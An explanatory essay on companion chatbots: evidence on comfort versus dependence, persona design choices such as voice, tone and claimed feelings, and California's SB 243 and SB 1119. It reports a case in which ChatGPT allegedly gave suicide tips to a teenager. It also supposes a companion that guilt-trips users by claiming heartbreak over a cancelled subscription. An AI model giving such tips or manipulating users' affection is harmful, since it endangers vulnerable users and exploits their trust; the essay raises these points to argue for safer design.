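*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Judiciary, describes companion chatbots as AI systems marketed to give emotional support, simulate friendships or romances, and fulfill social needs. It says they can comfort people but can also cause harm, especially to children.

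There is good evidence that support from AI can comfort people in the short term. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor unpleasant experiences, such as a rude remark. People supported by AI were less afraid of being judged than people supported by a human, and this made them feel better afterwards. AI also seemed more empathetic than they expected, which made its support seem more effective. Raveendhran and Foulk cite work by De Freitas and colleagues in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person.

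Part of this benefit seems to depend on people perceiving little mind in the AI. According to Raveendhran and Foulk, people worry less about being judged by AI because they expect it to have little capacity for emotion and no social motive to think badly of them. A companion that convinced its users it had feelings might therefore lose one of its advantages, since they could start to worry about disappointing it.

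These studies are much less informative about dependence. They measured well-being immediately after a conversation, whereas dependence on a companion would develop over weeks or months. To find out whether companions cause dependence, researchers would need to assign some people to use one for several months, then compare how much time they spend with friends and how hard they find it to stop.

Colombatto and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked participants how often they used social AI apps such as Replika and Character.AI, on an eight-step scale from never to more than once a day. Each step up the scale was associated with a 4.5-point higher rating of ChatGPT's consciousness. More frequent users also took ChatGPT's advice slightly less often, so they were not simply more trusting of AI. Using these apps may lead people to see more consciousness in AI, or people who already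 see it may be more interested in the apps.

Most evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases. In the best-known case, Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so people can confide in a product that isn't marketed as a companion. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* refers to several high-profile incidents in which people took extreme actions after becoming closely attached to chatbots.

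Such cases show that serious harm can occur, but neither they nor average benefits show how often. Suppose a companion chatbot seriously harms 20 of every million users. A study of 3,341 people would then include an average of 0.07 of them (3,341 × 20 / 1,000,000), so it would probably include none. The chatbot could cheer up most of its users and still be very dangerous to a few.

A companion chatbot can therefore be much more hazardous than its users fear. Someone who feels better after every conversation has little reason to suspect that the chatbot would handle a crisis badly. The risk may also come from the user's affection for the chatbot rather than misplaced trust in its advice. In the dictator game, people gave more money to robots that could feel pain. A companion that said it would be heartbroken if the user canceled a subscription would appeal to the same generosity.

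### Design choices, one at a time

A human name alone seems to do little to make a chatbot more human-like. People rated the financial chatbot almost equally human-like whether it was called David or bot#156, with a difference of 0.007 points on a seven-point scale. Iris had a voice and a gender as well as a name. Neither experiment measured the name's effects on perceived agency and perceived experience separately.

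A human voice is a more plausible explanation for Iris's effect, but we can't be sure because Iris's features were tested together. Reani and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Cohn and colleagues varied a language model's wording and whether it spoke. People who found the system more human-like thought its information was more accurate and saw less risk from possible misinformation.

In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,530 American adults responded to a system that gave its answers either as text alone or as text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "The system". Adults aged 18 to 26 responded differently from older generations to both changes. Developers should therefore be wary of testing a persona only on students, as Jang and colleagues did.

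A friendly tone had the clearest effect on how human-like the financial chatbot seemed, raising ratings by 0.29 points, compared with 0.20 for a photograph. The effect was still small (d = 0.18), and tone did not detectably change trust.

How a company presents a product also matters. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people attribute different mental capacities to language models when the models are presented as companions. The wording of news stories seems to matter less. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people a news story written in either human-like or computational terms, and the wording did not affect how much mind they attributed to language models. This may help explain why Hou and colleagues found little effect of human-like wording on people's views of AI.

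When an AI claims to have feelings, people see it as more able to feel, as the check on Cure's scripts confirmed. The effect of these claims on caution is harder to predict. They made Cure seem more competent when it had a human face, but people who saw more feeling in ChatGPT were slightly less willing to take its advice on facts.

Displays of initiative, such as starting a conversation or booking an appointment without being asked, should mainly affect perceived agency. Corion's autonomy slightly raised perceived harm, but reading about an assistant that loses interest in its work is different from using one that helpfully reschedules a meeting. People should be more careful with a system that can act without permission, because it can do damage before anybody notices, but a persona that hid this ability would make them less careful.

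Reminding people that a chatbot is an AI corrects the mistaken belief that it is human, but it may not change how much mind they see in it. *The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people kept attributing minds to a system after learning it was artificial. Reminders can also make the conversation less comforting. Raveendhran and Foulk describe a study by Yin and colleagues in which people felt less heard when they learned that a response came from AI, even though the response was identical.

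### Whether to remove signs of feeling

One argument for removing signs of feeling from chatbots is that they can mislead people. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that users who wrongly attribute mental states to language models may give them misplaced trust or empathy, invest in the relationship and neglect other people. Signs of feeling also don't show whether a product is safe. If a chatbot says it cares about a user, the user may expect it to notice a crisis, but whether it does depends on its training and safeguards.

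The main objection is that people value warmth and may benefit from it. Someone with nobody to talk to after a humiliating day may be much better off with a kind chatbot than a list of helpline numbers. Students felt closest to the human-looking version of Cure when it described pain of its own, and closeness might encourage some people to discuss problems they would otherwise hide.

But a chatbot can be warm without claiming to feel anything. It can write "That sounds humiliating, and it makes sense that you're upset" without adding that it is upset too. The faceless version of Cure did best when it talked about someone else's pain rather than its own. Raveendhran and Foulk's results suggest that people can find an AI empathetic while expecting it to feel very little.

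Another worry is that training a model not to claim feelings could make it worse at understanding people. Kim, Street and colleagues studied the effects of safety training in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, and concluded that a model's tendency to attribute a mind to itself is separable from its ability to work out what others think and feel. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the tendency without damaging the ability.

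Another objection is that nobody knows for certain whether an AI could have feelings. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls the basis for attributing minds to AI one of the central open questions in cognitive science. If a future system did have feelings, training it to deny them would also mislead users. A developer could instead have the product describe the uncertainty when asked and avoid volunteering claims either way.

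For now, the better default seems to be a persona that keeps a kind tone but doesn't claim to have feelings, especially in products for children or people in distress. The case for this default rests more on honesty than on proven safety. To test safety, researchers would need to give people AI companions that differ only in whether they claim to have feelings, then compare dependence and harm over several months.

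### Rules on personas

California has gone further than most states in regulating companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's first law on them, SB 243, in October 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as one of the first such laws, along with one in New York, and the first with protections specifically for minors. The table summarizes SB 243, along with a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed and a law he signed in September 2026. It draws on Fortune (2025), LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the California State Assembly and Lecher.

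| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think it was human; reminders every three hours for minors; a plan for handling talk of suicide |
| AB 1064 | Vetoed | Would have kept companion chatbots from minors if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions |
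| SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Time limits for minors; safety plans; alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm |

Children's advocates thought SB 243 was too weak. The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, who said the bill offered "minimal protections" after pressure from the technology industry. SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, had broader support, including from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

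The notices and reminders address the persona most directly, but a teenager can know that a companion is an AI and still believe that it loves her. If she talks to it for two hours every evening, she may also never reach the three-hour reminder. Time limits and alerts to parents do not depend on what she believes about its mind. However, a teenager who knows that the chatbot may contact her parents might stop telling it when she is in danger. State bills that deny AI legal personhood concern an AI's legal status rather than how a product presents itself.

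China has proposed a broader approach to dependence. In December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users. Providers would have to warn people about excessive use and intervene if users showed signs of addiction. They would also have to monitor users' emotions, which would create a privacy risk.

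SB 243 may produce better evidence on harm. The law requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, and Digital Policy Alert lists July 1, 2027 as the start of this reporting. An increase in referrals would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users were in distress, that chatbots had become better at recognizing distress, or that more people were using chatbots.
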